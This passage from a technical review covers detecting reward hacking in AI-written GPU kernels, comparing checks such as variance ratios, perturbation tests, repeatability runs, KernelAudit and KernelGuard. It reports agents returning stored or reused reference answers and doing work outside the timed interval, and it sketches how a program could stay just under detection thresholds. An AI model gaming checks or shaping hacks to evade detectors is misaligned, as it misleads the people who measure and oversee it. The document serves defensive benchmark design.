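The ratio of the candidate's output variance to the reference's is also useful in the timing loop, where many harnesses don't compare outputs with the reference. The harness can measure the reference's variance once in advance, then give every timed call new data and calculate the candidate's variance over those calls. A program that replays one stored answer has a ratio of 0, even on a task whose outputs normally vary. The ratio is noisier because the two programs no longer run on the same inputs, but a value of 0 is still easy to recognize.

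A normal ratio doesn't prove that the output depends on the input, since random noise of the right size also gives a ratio of 1. To distinguish these cases, compute the correlation between the two programs' outputs on the same inputs, which is close to 1 for a correct program and close to 0 for noise.

Turing's *Introducing KernelQuest* (2026) describes a benchmark of 100 tasks whose harness checks whether outputs change with the input and whether they occupy fresh memory. The company reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash returned stale or constant output in 98 of 300 runs, which made up 41% of its failures.

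### Rejecting zeros and changing single elements

The simplest related check, which Lin and colleagues use in *SOL-ExecBench*, is to reject all-zero outputs. It catches the fake softmax with almost no computation, but it would miss a version that fills the array with 1/393,216 instead of zeros. That array has the right average and sum, and is detectable only by its lack of variation.

A perturbation test changes one input element and compares the change in the candidate's output with the change in the reference's. If a program ignores a share *f* of its input, *k* changes at random positions will include at least one ignored element with probability

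1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

If a program averages only the first tenth of its input, changing two randomly chosen elements, one at a time, has a 99% chance of exposing it. For a kernel that skips one row in ten, it takes 29 such changes to have a 95% chance. For an elementwise operation such as ReLU, a single run can test every position, because each output depends on only one input element.

The change to the input has to be large enough to move the correct output by more than the tolerance. Adding 1 to one of a million numbers moves their mean by 0.000001, far below the tolerance, but adding 100,000 moves it by 0.1. In the softmax task, setting one element to about 13.4 raises its correct softmax output to one half. A program that returns zeros is then wrong by 0.5 and fails the ordinary check.

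*KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea inside a program, replacing the results of suspicious library calls with random noise of similar size and running the rest as usual. If the final output changes by more than 0.1%, the program depends on the library's work. This test exposes a stock PyTorch operation passed off as a custom kernel, but it needs more access than the other tests because the harness has to intercept the calls.

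### Four versions of the same input

In KernelBench-Verified, Zhang and colleagues vary the inputs more widely. Their hidden tests use the same four versions of the data as their search for constant outputs, and a kernel has to give the right answer on all of them. Tripling the original numbers can expose overflow and accumulated rounding errors, dividing them by 100 can expose errors near zero, and negating them exposes shortcuts that work only for positive data.

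On the 29 tasks (11.6%) where only these tests made a difference, at least one of the seven models had a kernel that passed the standard test but failed a hidden one. All but three of these tasks were single operations. Negation caught the most failures.

Many of the failures were ordinary bugs. One GPT-5.5 kernel for group normalization calculated the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This subtraction can lose most of its accurate digits when the two terms are nearly equal. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the original numbers but reached 0.236 when the team tripled them and 0.089 when the team divided them by 100. The 11.6% figure therefore measures how often narrow test data hid a wrong answer, whatever the cause.

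Du and colleagues measured how well these tests catch faults by planting some in correct CUDA programs, such as removing a bounds check or swapping two indices. They counted a fault only if some valid input could expose it. KernelBench's official check, which uses five random inputs, missed 16.9% of 7,384 such faults. On a slightly larger set that included whole networks, KernelBench-Verified caught 8.5 percentage points more of the faults than the official check did. Its extra input versions contributed 4.0 points and its tighter tolerance 4.5.

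Scaling can also miss a fake when the original numbers are all positive, because every version then contains numbers of only one sign. A program could check only the first element, then return its input if that element is positive and zeros if it is negative. It would pass as ReLU on all four versions. Testing a single array with mixed signs would expose it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could anticipate their fixed transformations.

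Gemini 3 Flash wrote another kernel that passed all four versions. The task normalizes 32 groups of numbers to length 1, joins them into one long vector and normalizes that as well. The joined vector normally has length √32, so the kernel divides by √32 without computing the actual length. This is correct unless a group is zero or nearly zero, because normalizing such a group leaves its length below 1. Multiplying all the inputs by a constant is unlikely to produce such a group, so a tester would have to build one deliberately.

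Du and colleagues did better by choosing inputs for each task. Two inputs per task caught 98.0% of the planted faults, and 94.8% of faults that had not been used to choose the inputs. Ordinary random data was still necessary because 90 of the faults showed up only with it. In an array of mostly zeros, a program that reads the wrong element usually just reads another zero.

### Keeping the reference's answer out of reach

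A program that computes nothing can pass all of these tests if it receives memory that still contains the reference's answer. The variance ratio is then exactly 1, and the output changes correctly whenever the input does. METR removed one result from its KernelBench study because it was far too fast, and attributed the speed to this kind of memory reuse.

Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, keep the reference output until the comparison is finished, so PyTorch can't give its memory to the candidate before then. This requires extra memory for one output.

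Running the candidate before the reference also stops it from reusing the reference's output for that input. Martínez and Sorensen (2026) report that the developers of Kevin, a model trained to write kernels, made this change after the model reused reference outputs. With several test inputs, the candidate might still find the output for the previous input, but that output will fail the tolerance check unless the task's outputs barely vary.

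An exact match with PyTorch's output can be a warning sign, since different programs normally round differently. If a supposedly new kernel for a large sum matches PyTorch to the last bit on every input, it may be calling PyTorch's own routine or returning PyTorch's answer. For ReLU, an exact match is normal because the operation requires no rounding.

### A 104-fold speedup from a kernel that read garbage

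Wafer's *Case Study* (2026), the company's own account, describes a fake speedup that passed the tolerance check but failed a repeatability test. In January 2026, Wafer reported that its AI agent had written a kernel for an AMD MI300X that combined a matrix product, dropout and softmax, and appeared to be 104.89 times faster than PyTorch.

The kernel needed shared memory, a small, fast block of on-chip storage that the MI300X limits to 65,536 bytes per group of threads. One array of 16,384 numbers filled it exactly. The agent had also declared two arrays of 32 numbers each for the softmax, which put the total 256 bytes over the limit. The version of AMD's software that Wafer used launched the kernel anyway. According to Wafer, the kernel then read and wrote uninitialized memory when it used the two small arrays, and it returned garbage after 0.020 milliseconds (ms).

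The garbage output passed because most correct values of a softmax over 16,384 numbers are far smaller than the 0.001 error that the harness allowed. Wafer's team noticed the speedup only because it looked implausible. They ran the kernel through their existing defences again, and it still passed. The kernel would not launch on a newer version of AMD's software.

The team then added a check that runs the kernel several times on the same input and requires bitwise identical outputs. Their harness already made repeated calls to compare timings, but it discarded the outputs. A kernel that returns leftover memory instead of a computed result will usually fail this check, because that memory tends to change between calls. The team also began clearing PyTorch's cache of unused memory between calls, because a kernel that returned the same leftover data each time would pass.

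Comparing the runtime with the GPU's memory bandwidth should also have caught this kernel. The weight matrix has 16,384 rows and columns and occupies 1.07 gigabytes in 32-bit form. The MI300X can move 5.3 terabytes per second, so reading the matrix takes at least 0.20 ms, ten times as long as the kernel ran. The kernel therefore can't have computed most of the matrix product, whatever the two small arrays contained. Tripling the inputs might also have exposed the problem. With KernelBench's usual random data and untrained weights, the largest correct outputs would then reach a few thousandths, and a nearly uniform answer would fail at a tolerance of 0.001.

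The case looks more like an accident, although Wafer presents it as reward hacking. The excess is exactly the size of two arrays that a softmax kernel would normally use, and an agent that meant to skip the work would not have needed those arrays.

A GPU kernel's output can depend on data other than its arguments. *Racer* (2026), a study of bugs in GPU programs, lists this among the reasons why comparing outputs on random inputs is insufficient, under the heading "Not every input is an argument". It found 82 bugs in 2,408 kernels from 41 production-quality libraries, where such comparisons are standard practice.

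### Honest programs whose output changes between runs

Repeatability tests can flag a correct program if the order in which it adds numbers changes between runs, because rounding can make the sum depend on the order. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million because the format can't hold the last digit. Subtracting 100 million then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1.

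A parallel sum that always adds in the same order gives the same bits on every run, even if they differ from PyTorch's. If threads instead use atomicAdd to add their results to a shared total as they finish, the order can vary, so the last digits can change from run to run.

Nondeterministic output seems to be rare, at least for simple operations. Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues (2026), in *RESOLVE*, examined 100 kernels that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for KernelBench's single operations. Only one used atomicAdd on floating-point numbers, and the others appeared to be deterministic. The rate is probably higher for training code, where many threads often add to the same gradient.

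In KernelAudit, Li, Song and colleagues treat the result as inconclusive if changing outputs prevent a fair comparison. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues instead treat any difference between runs as a failure. They also deliberately delay selected memory operations, because a fault that depends on thread timing may not appear in ordinary repetitions. With their full method, which adds a formal proof that candidate and reference perform the same computation, they found two incorrect kernels in the KernelBench sample, although every kernel in it had passed the benchmark's own tests.

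A harness can avoid most false alarms by measuring the size of the differences. It divides the output's variance across repeated runs on one input by its variance across different inputs. This ratio is normally tiny when repeated runs differ only by rounding, and about 1 when the program returns garbage unrelated to its input.

Some programs, such as one that picks the next word of a text at random, are supposed to give different answers on the same input. Fixing the random seed may not help, because a correct candidate can use the random numbers in a different order. The harness then has to compare the distribution of results over many runs. Lin and colleagues use special evaluators for such tasks.

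### Honest programs whose output does not change

The variance ratio is unreliable when the reference's output hardly varies. For example, tanh approaches 1 for large inputs, and in 32-bit arithmetic it rounds to exactly 1 for inputs above about 9. If every test input is above that, the reference's variance is zero and the ratio is undefined. If a few outputs differ in the last digit, the ratio only compares one program's rounding with the other's. A harness should skip the test when the reference's variation is no larger than rounding error, and try inputs from a range where the reference's output varies more.

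The negated inputs in KernelBench-Verified are a similar case, because the correct ReLU output for them is all zeros. A check that rejected all-zero outputs without comparing them to the reference output would fail every correct kernel.

Outputs with few distinct values need a different measure. For example, an operation may return the index of the smallest number in a column, and the variance of an index means little. The harness can instead count how many outputs change between two random inputs. With 256 numbers per column, about 99.6% of the indices should change, whereas none will if the program returns a fixed index. Changing one input element at random is a poor test because the smallest number usually stays where it was.

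Some correct outputs depend only on the size of the input. A causal attention mask, which stops a language model from using later words, is the same for every text of a given length. At a fixed length, the reference implementation's output is constant too, so the harness can only test whether a program's output depends on its input by changing the length.

More extreme test data can also make correct programs fail. Du and colleagues found that a correct program for summing 4,096 numbers with mixed signs failed once they multiplied the inputs by more than about 300. The large numbers cancelled, and the rounding error left over exceeded the tolerance. Much larger numbers of a single sign caused no failures, because the true sum was also large and the relative tolerance therefore allowed a larger error. They also reconstructed a test recipe from *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU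 Kernels* (2026), with inputs spanning six orders of magnitude, and it rejected correct kernels 107 times.

In *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (2026), the most aggressive inputs, which included infinities and invalid numbers, caught 99% of the failures in ten faulty kernels but had a false-positive rate of 94% on 16 correct ones. The false positives occurred because the harness rejected invalid outputs even when the candidate agreed with the reference.

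First running the reference on each new input removes some bad tests. Zhang and colleagues dropped 2 of their 1,000 combinations of task and input version because the reference failed or returned infinities or invalid numbers. A reference can also return finite numbers that are too inaccurate for a fair comparison, so Li, Song and colleagues run it in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic and give no verdict if the two results differ too much.

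### Correct answers computed outside the timed interval

None of these probes detects a program that computes the right answer but does the work when the timer isn't measuring it. If the program does the work on a second stream, or delays it until the comparison, its output varies as the reference's does. The variance ratio is 1, every perturbation has the right effect, and repeated runs agree. A program that replaces the clock also passes, because this doesn't change its output. The eigensolver that stored its answers before the timer started returned a correct decomposition for every matrix in the contest.

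Copying the output as soon as the timer stops would catch some of these programs. The harness can place the copy in the main stream directly after the second timing marker. If the real work is still running on another stream, the copy contains unfinished results and fails the tolerance check. This does not catch a program that finished the work before the timer started, so every timed call also needs new data.

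## Combining the checks and deciding what counts as a hack

Legitimate programs can trigger any of the three checks, so a flag is a reason to investigate, not proof of a hack. Whoever runs the benchmark then has to publish the speedup, reject it, or withhold it until more is known.

### An order of work

Thorough investigation is slow, so it makes sense to run the quickest checks first and save the slower ones for results that need them.

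1. Run the cheap checks on every result. Once the reference has run, it takes almost no extra time to compare the runtime with the floor and the output's variance with the reference's.
2. Repeat the measurement under changed conditions if a check raised a flag or the result is near the top of the ranking. Useful changes are new contents, other sizes, a new process for each call, and a forced wait for all GPU work to finish.
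3. Review the source code. A language model can do the first reading, and it should have the measurements from the earlier steps.
4. Give the unclear cases to a person. That person should also read a random sample of unflagged programs, because otherwise nobody will know how many hacks the earlier steps miss.

Teams differ on when to review the code. Tehrani and colleagues save money by using a language model only on programs that have passed an automatic trace. Lin and colleagues have one read every submission before it runs, which costs more but can stop a program that opens files without permission. *GPUPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents write physics simulations, uses ordinary code to enforce explicit rules, such as a ban on launching kernels during memory allocation, and a language model for questions that depend on context, such as whether the agent went online. A run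 must pass all four checks, and a missing verdict does not count as a pass.

### Rejecting a result or withholding approval

KernelAudit, by Li, Song and colleagues, distinguishes evidence that a program broke the rules from a lack of enough evidence to approve it. It checks whether the answers are right, whether the program did the required work itself, and whether the measured time covers that work. A program fails if the audit finds a violation on any of these points, even if other checks are missing. It passes only if every required check ran and found nothing. Otherwise, such as when a tool crashes before any violation is found, the result is inconclusive and the audit issues no certificate.

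Of 716 cases, 172 passed, 397 failed and 147 were inconclusive. Human reviewers looked at 19 of the inconclusive ones, judged eight defective and eight sound, and could not settle the other three. Treating all inconclusive programs as defective, or all as sound, would therefore have been wrong about half the time.

One of the timing tests looks for work hidden on a second stream. A program that hides work should take longer when the harness waits for the whole GPU to finish. The audit times each program with and without this wait and divides the first median by the second. It withholds the certificate if four conditions hold:

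- The ratio is at least 3.
- The lower end of the ratio's 95% interval is also at least 3.
- The gap is at least 0.05 milliseconds (ms).
- The evidence points to this program and not to something else in the same process.

The extra time must therefore be at least twice the visible runtime before the rule applies.

A large gap never leads to a rejection, because the test missed a program that the team had built to hide work in this way. But a missed cheat shows only that the test is insensitive, and false alarms are a better reason for this caution. An earlier batch, in which programs shared a process, produced 114 timing alarms, but when the team ran the programs in isolation, the largest ratio was 1.046. The check for replaced timing functions caught both of its planted cheats and can lead to a rejection.

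A second test checks whether the machine is steady enough to measure any speedup. It times two identical copies of the reference, so any difference between them is noise. After 10 warm-up calls, it takes three batches of 20 timings per copy in alternating order. The standard deviation of each copy's timings must be at most 5% of their mean, and the order of the calls may change the result by at most 5%. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two runtimes must contain 1 and be no wider than 0.1.

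This test withheld 394 of 577 speedups (68%), 285 of them because the reference's own runtime varied too much. The test never times the candidate, so a failure is not evidence against the candidate. Short tasks failed most often, with only 17% passing when the reference took less than 0.5 ms, compared with 57% when it took 2 ms or more. The machine was shared and its clock speed was not locked, which may explain part of the variation.

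The same distinction can apply to the three behavioural checks. The decisions in the table are suggestions based on how each check can go wrong.

| Observation | Decision | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime below the floor | Withhold the speedup | Recount the bytes, clear the cache and rerun on new data |
| Still below a confirmed bandwidth floor | Reject the measurement | Find out whether the program or the clock is at fault |
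| Runtime flat in size | Withhold the speedup | Run the reference on the same sizes and change the contents |
| Fast on repeated contents, slow on new ones | Reject the speedup for new inputs | Publish the slower time, or both if the rules allow stored answers |
| Correct but slow at other sizes | Limit the claim to the tested sizes | Time more sizes |
| Output constant while the reference's clearly varies | Reject as a wrong answer | Confirm with an input that moves the answer beyond the tolerance |

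Li, Song and colleagues also used their audit to choose kernels for 232 tasks, with five candidates for each. It approved a kernel for only 62 tasks, while six existing validators each approved one for between 93 and 210. Human reviewers found a violation in one of the 62 approved kernels and had not reviewed another. The reviewers rejected between 15% and 40% of the kernels that the other validators selected. The audit's choices were much safer, but it left nearly three quarters of the tasks without a kernel, mostly for lack of evidence.

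### What the rules allow

Some disputes are about whether the rules allow what a program did. One handwritten kernel in robust-kbench implements a layer of the Llama language model. NVIDIA's library does the matrix products, which take 99.6% of the GPU time, and the custom code handles only a small step between them. KernelAudit failed the kernel because its rules required programs to do the core work themselves. Two human annotators accepted it because the code included the disclosure "unchanged GEMMs", meaning that it left the matrix products to the library.

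The annotators disagreed with each other on 29 of 120 programs, most often about library use. Judged by their final labels, the audit caught about 96% of the defective programs but rejected about 37% of the sound ones. Some of these false alarms come from differences over the rules, so not all of the 37% is audit error.

Stored answers raise the same difficulty, as the eigensolver contest showed. The programs that Gallego graded by how they fail at untested sizes raise it too. A benchmark can settle most of these cases in advance by stating which library calls, number formats, input sizes and kinds of stored data it allows.

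Deciding whether a speedup counts seldom requires knowing whether the author meant to cheat. The hinge-loss kernel that used the wrong target for each prediction looks like an ordinary mistake, but its speedup of 8.3 should not count because its answers are wrong. Intent matters more when a benchmark publishes a hacking rate or bans an entrant.

### KernelGuard in live competitions

*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* (Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, ICML 2026) describes a detector used in three live contests for AMD GPU kernels on KernelBot, a platform whose evaluation code is public. The detector, KernelGuard, combines expert-written rules, conservative floor checks, and a language model that can use tools to look for cheating. When the model is highly confident that it has found a hack, the system turns the finding into a fixed, human-readable rule that takes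 little compute to run on later submissions.

It matters that the checks take little compute because the contests received 182,798 submissions in 32 days, or about 5,700 a day. At that rate, an audit like KernelAudit, with a median run time of about one minute, would keep four GPUs busy around the clock.

The team counted 4,889 hacks among 141,800 submissions (3.45%) before KernelGuard and 152 among 40,998 (0.37%) afterwards. At the earlier rate, the second group would have contained about 1,414 hacks. The drop is too large to be due to chance, unless a few entrants resubmitting the same exploit account for much of the earlier total.

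What the fall means depends on how the hacks were counted. If a fraction *p* of submissions are hacks, and the counting method catches a share *d* of them and wrongly counts a share *f* of honest programs, the measured rate is

*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

The measured rate can fall because *p* falls, which is the aim, or because *d* falls as entrants move to hacks that the method does not detect. In an extreme case with no false alarms, 3.83% of submissions could be hacks throughout, and a method that caught 90% of them at first and 10% later would produce the same measured rates. Entrants and tasks may also change during a contest. Much of the fall probably does reflect less use of known exploits, since entrants gain nothing from them once a detector blocks them, but the two counts are not enough to rule out a move to unknown ones.

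Rescanning both periods with the same version of the detector would remove one source of doubt. KernelBot publishes competition submissions with their code, and the released version of KernelGuard can scan such files in bulk. A rescan would still miss any hack the detector isn't designed to catch, so people would also have to read a random sample of the unflagged submissions. If they read 300 and found no hacks, they could be 95% confident that the rate among unflagged submissions was below about 1%. In the second period, 1% of the unflagged submissions would be about 408 hacks, more than twice the number counted. To lower the limit to 0.1%, they would have to read about 3,000 submissions and find no hacks.

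### Why most flags can be wrong

When hacks become rare, a larger share of flags are false alarms, even if the detector is as good as before. Suppose that a detector catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 2% of honest programs. The share of its flags that are right is

0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*)).

The table applies this to 100,000 submissions at each of the two rates from the KernelGuard study.

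| | 3.45% hacks | 0.37% hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 3,450 | 370 |
| Hacks flagged | 3,105 | 333 |
| Honest programs flagged | 1,931 | 1,993 |
| Share of flags that are right | 62% | 14% |

More than a third of automatic rejections would be wrong at the higher rate, and six out of seven would be wrong at the lower rate of 0.37%. For 90% of flags to be correct at the lower rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.04%.

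The 90% and 2% are assumptions. If KernelGuard's 152 hacks are unreviewed flags, its false-alarm rate must be below 2%, because at that rate honest programs alone would have produced more than 800 flags in the second period.

KernelAudit shows that the reliability of a failing verdict depends heavily on how many of the programs are defective. In the human review, about 76% of its failing verdicts were right, after weighting the sample to represent all the audited programs. Given the audit's error rates, this implies that about 55% of the programs on which it reached a verdict were defective. If only 3.45% were defective and the error rates stayed the same, about 8% of failing verdicts would be right. A contest that allowed library calls would avoid many of those false alarms if it first changed the audit's rules.

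Different actions should have different thresholds, because rejecting a result automatically requires much stronger evidence than flagging it for review. KernelGuard's released version has a default profile and a strict one, which its documentation calls a "higher-recall review mode". Flags from a strict profile can help people decide where to look.

Benchmark designers also have to measure how often their checks are wrong. In the Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs*, auditors do this by running kernels already known to be correct, broken or deceptive through the verifiers. The correct kernels should include unusually fast ones, such as the diagonal-matrix kernel, because testing only ordinary ones will make the false-alarm rate look too low.

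### Flags with a common cause

Flags from several checks are not necessarily independent evidence. In the example above, a hack is 45 times as likely as an honest program to raise a flag (90% against 2%). If a second check had the same error rates and were independent of the first, two flags would multiply the odds of a hack by 45 twice. At a hacking rate of 0.37%, the probability of a hack would rise from 14% after one flag to 88% after two.

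But the checks often respond to the same cause. Wafer's faulty softmax kernel, for example, exceeded the chip's shared memory, which caused both an impossible runtime and garbage output that passed the tolerance check.

Honest programs can also raise several flags for one reason. If a task's correct answer is always zero, a program that returns zeros can run faster than a runtime floor based on the input arrays. Its output never changes, and its runtime barely changes with problem size if the output is small. All three flags then come from a flaw in the task.

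The second flag should therefore count only for the evidence it adds to the first. Suppose that, among programs that trigger the first check, the second check flags 90% of the hacks and half of the honest programs. The second flag then multiplies the odds of a hack by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, instead of 45, and the probability of a hack after both flags is only 23%. A third check triggered by the same flaw might add no evidence.

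Requiring all three flags before rejecting a program would miss many hacks, because they raise only one or two. For example, a program that does its work on a second stream can have an impossibly short runtime but normal output. Rejecting every program with at least one flag would instead reject too many honest ones. If each check wrongly flags 2% of honest programs, the three together could wrongly reject from 2%, if they flag the same programs, to 6%, if they flag different ones.

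It helps to look for a single explanation that fits all the flags, then run a test that could rule it out, such as recalculating the runtime floor or rerunning the program on inputs with new contents. The test can show that a speedup is legitimate as well as expose a hack.

Flags on different programs can also share a cause, because agents tend to keep an exploit once they find it, as Hari and colleagues saw. Estimates of error rates should therefore group attempts from the same search.

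### How much code review adds

Zhang and colleagues tested whether review could find hacks that their other defences had missed. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, independently judged each of the 453 kernels that ran faster than PyTorch with TF32 enabled and passed the hidden tests. Each model was given the reference code and the measured speedup.

| Verdict | Kernels |
|---|---|
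| Both models flagged it | 6 |
| Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged it | 8 |
| Only GPT-5.5 flagged it | 34 |
| Neither flagged it | 405 |

Zhang and colleagues manually reviewed the six shared flags and cleared two as legitimate specialisations to a fixed shape. That left four hacks, or 0.9% of the kernels, although they sometimes call all six confirmed hacks. Three of the four are the hinge-loss kernel, the cumulative product that stops at zero, and the normalisation that assumes a fixed length. In the fourth, Claude Sonnet replaced the random starting state of a recurrent network with zeros. The starting state hardly affects the output after 512 steps, so the kernel passed, but it ran only 2% faster.

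None of the four faked its timing, and it is debatable whether at least two, the cumulative product and the hinge loss, are hacks. But counting only shared flags probably misses some wrong programs. Claude alone flagged eight kernels, which Zhang and colleagues describe as incorrect simplifications that happened to stay within the tolerance. Most of GPT-5.5's extra flags concerned invalid numbers and other edge cases.

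The low figure may not hold for agents that iterate against a harness. These models wrote each kernel from a single prompt, without seeing a score. Lin and colleagues' agents searched for faster programs over many attempts, and 14.5% of their submissions were hacks.

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) directly compares code review with hidden tests in ordinary programming. The researchers gave AI agents 154 hard contest problems and let them see and edit most of the tests, but hid 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. Three commercial agents produced 14 solutions that passed every visible test but failed a hidden one.

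| What human review found | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Hardcoded answers or other clear hacks | 7 |
| Shortcuts that work only for some inputs | 3 |
| Honest but too slow | 3 |
| Honest but missed an edge case | 1 |

A failed hidden test therefore identified a clear hack only half the time. Each of the four honest solutions failed just one hidden test, so the number of failures is a useful clue. The hidden tests also missed three of Claude Code's shortcuts, which passed every test.

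GPT-5, used as a judge, did better. On problems with clear specifications, it raised one false alarm and missed no known hacks. On the few problems whose tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the task, it raised two false alarms and missed two known hacks. These counts rest on only 12 confirmed hacks, and people did not check every unflagged solution, so the judge may have missed others.

Kernels are harder to review than contest solutions, which are short. Over all problems, Gabor and colleagues put the judge's false-alarm rate at 1% and its miss rate at 16.7%. They report that METR found the same miss rate on more complex tasks but a false-alarm rate of 4.6%. If 0.37% of submissions were hacks, about 24% of flagged submissions would be actual hacks at the 1% false-alarm rate, but only 6% at the 4.6% rate.

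Asking the same model several times does not remove this problem. GSO, a benchmark based on real software projects, uses GPT-5 to review patches and takes a majority vote over repeated verdicts. Shetty and Jain (2025) report that 18% of attempts were hacks that had passed the correctness tests, so the review caught many hacks that the tests missed. Voting evens out random differences between verdicts, but it cannot correct a mistake that the model makes every time. Shetty and Jain tuned the system by manually checking hundreds of the hacks it detected, which helps to reduce false alarms but cannot reveal the hacks it never flagged.

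### The cost to honest programmers

A false alarm can keep an honest entrant off a leaderboard. *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish* is a programmer's account of METR's Kernel Reward Hacking Challenge, in which entrants write a fast kernel for a kind of running sum and Claude reviews the code. The programmer set a standard tuning option that helps a kernel hide memory delays. The kernel passed the correctness tests, and Claude called it legitimate in its written review and reported no evidence of hacking. But the system still labelled it reward hacking and excluded it from the leaderboard. The kernel ran slightly slower than the programmer's baseline, so the option had not improved the score.

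This is one person's experience, and the contradiction between the review and the verdict suggests a software fault. But the harms the programmer lists are general. Entrants lose trust in the benchmark and avoid legitimate techniques that might raise a flag, and the leaderboard starts to favour code that looks safe over code that is fast.

False alarms are also unlikely to be spread evenly across programs. The floor check flags only very fast programs, and the size test can flag a program because its algorithm is better than the reference's. The false-alarm rate could therefore average 2% overall but be much higher among the best honest entries. The effect could be worse in training, where a model that receives no reward whenever a check wrongly flags its kernel may learn to avoid the optimisation that caused the flag.

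Existing validators reject some good programs. Among the 172 kernels that passed KernelAudit, the six other validators each rejected between 9 and 21, or 5% to 12%. Benchmark organizers can limit the harm by telling entrants which check failed, keeping the result pending, and offering a rerun before rejecting anything. Detailed feedback also helps people cheat, so it should name the type of problem without disclosing the test inputs.

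### Programs written to pass the checks

There is good evidence that AI agents adapt to the harness. The eigensolver entry is one example, and the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab saw new exploits after each patch to KernelBench. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) sets up this cycle of exploits and patches deliberately. One agent attacks a verifier, another repairs it, and a third confirms that legitimate solutions still pass.

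A natural inference is that agents will also learn to stay just inside a known threshold. For the 4096 by 4096 matrix product on an H100 at 1,500 megahertz, the detector flags runtimes below 0.165 ms. A program that copies a stored answer could finish in about 0.040 ms and then wait another 0.125 ms. It would pass the floor check and still appear more than twice as fast as any real TF32 computation could be. If the wait grew in proportion to the work, the program could also pass a simple size test. A program on a second stream could keep its timing gap at 2.9 to stay under KernelAudit's limit of 3. Li, Song and colleagues did not test their audit against programs that adapt to it.

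The floor check would still limit how large a speedup such a program could fake. A cluster of runtimes just above the threshold would also be suspicious, except on simple memory-bound tasks, where legitimate kernels can run that close to the floor.

Public detectors make it easier to adapt hacks to avoid detection. For example, anyone can install KernelGuard's released version and run it on a program before submitting it. But public rules help honest entrants avoid accidental violations. A reasonable compromise is to publish the rules and the types of check but draw the input contents, sizes and order of calls at random for each evaluation.

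Some checks are hard to evade even when everyone knows about them. If every timed call uses new input values and the harness waits for all GPU work to finish before checking every output, a stored answer won't help, whatever the detector's threshold. For checks that depend on a threshold, a team training a model can keep at least one out of the reward and use it only for auditing. If flags become rarer on the rewarded checks but not on the audit, the model has probably learned to avoid detection rather than to stop cheating.
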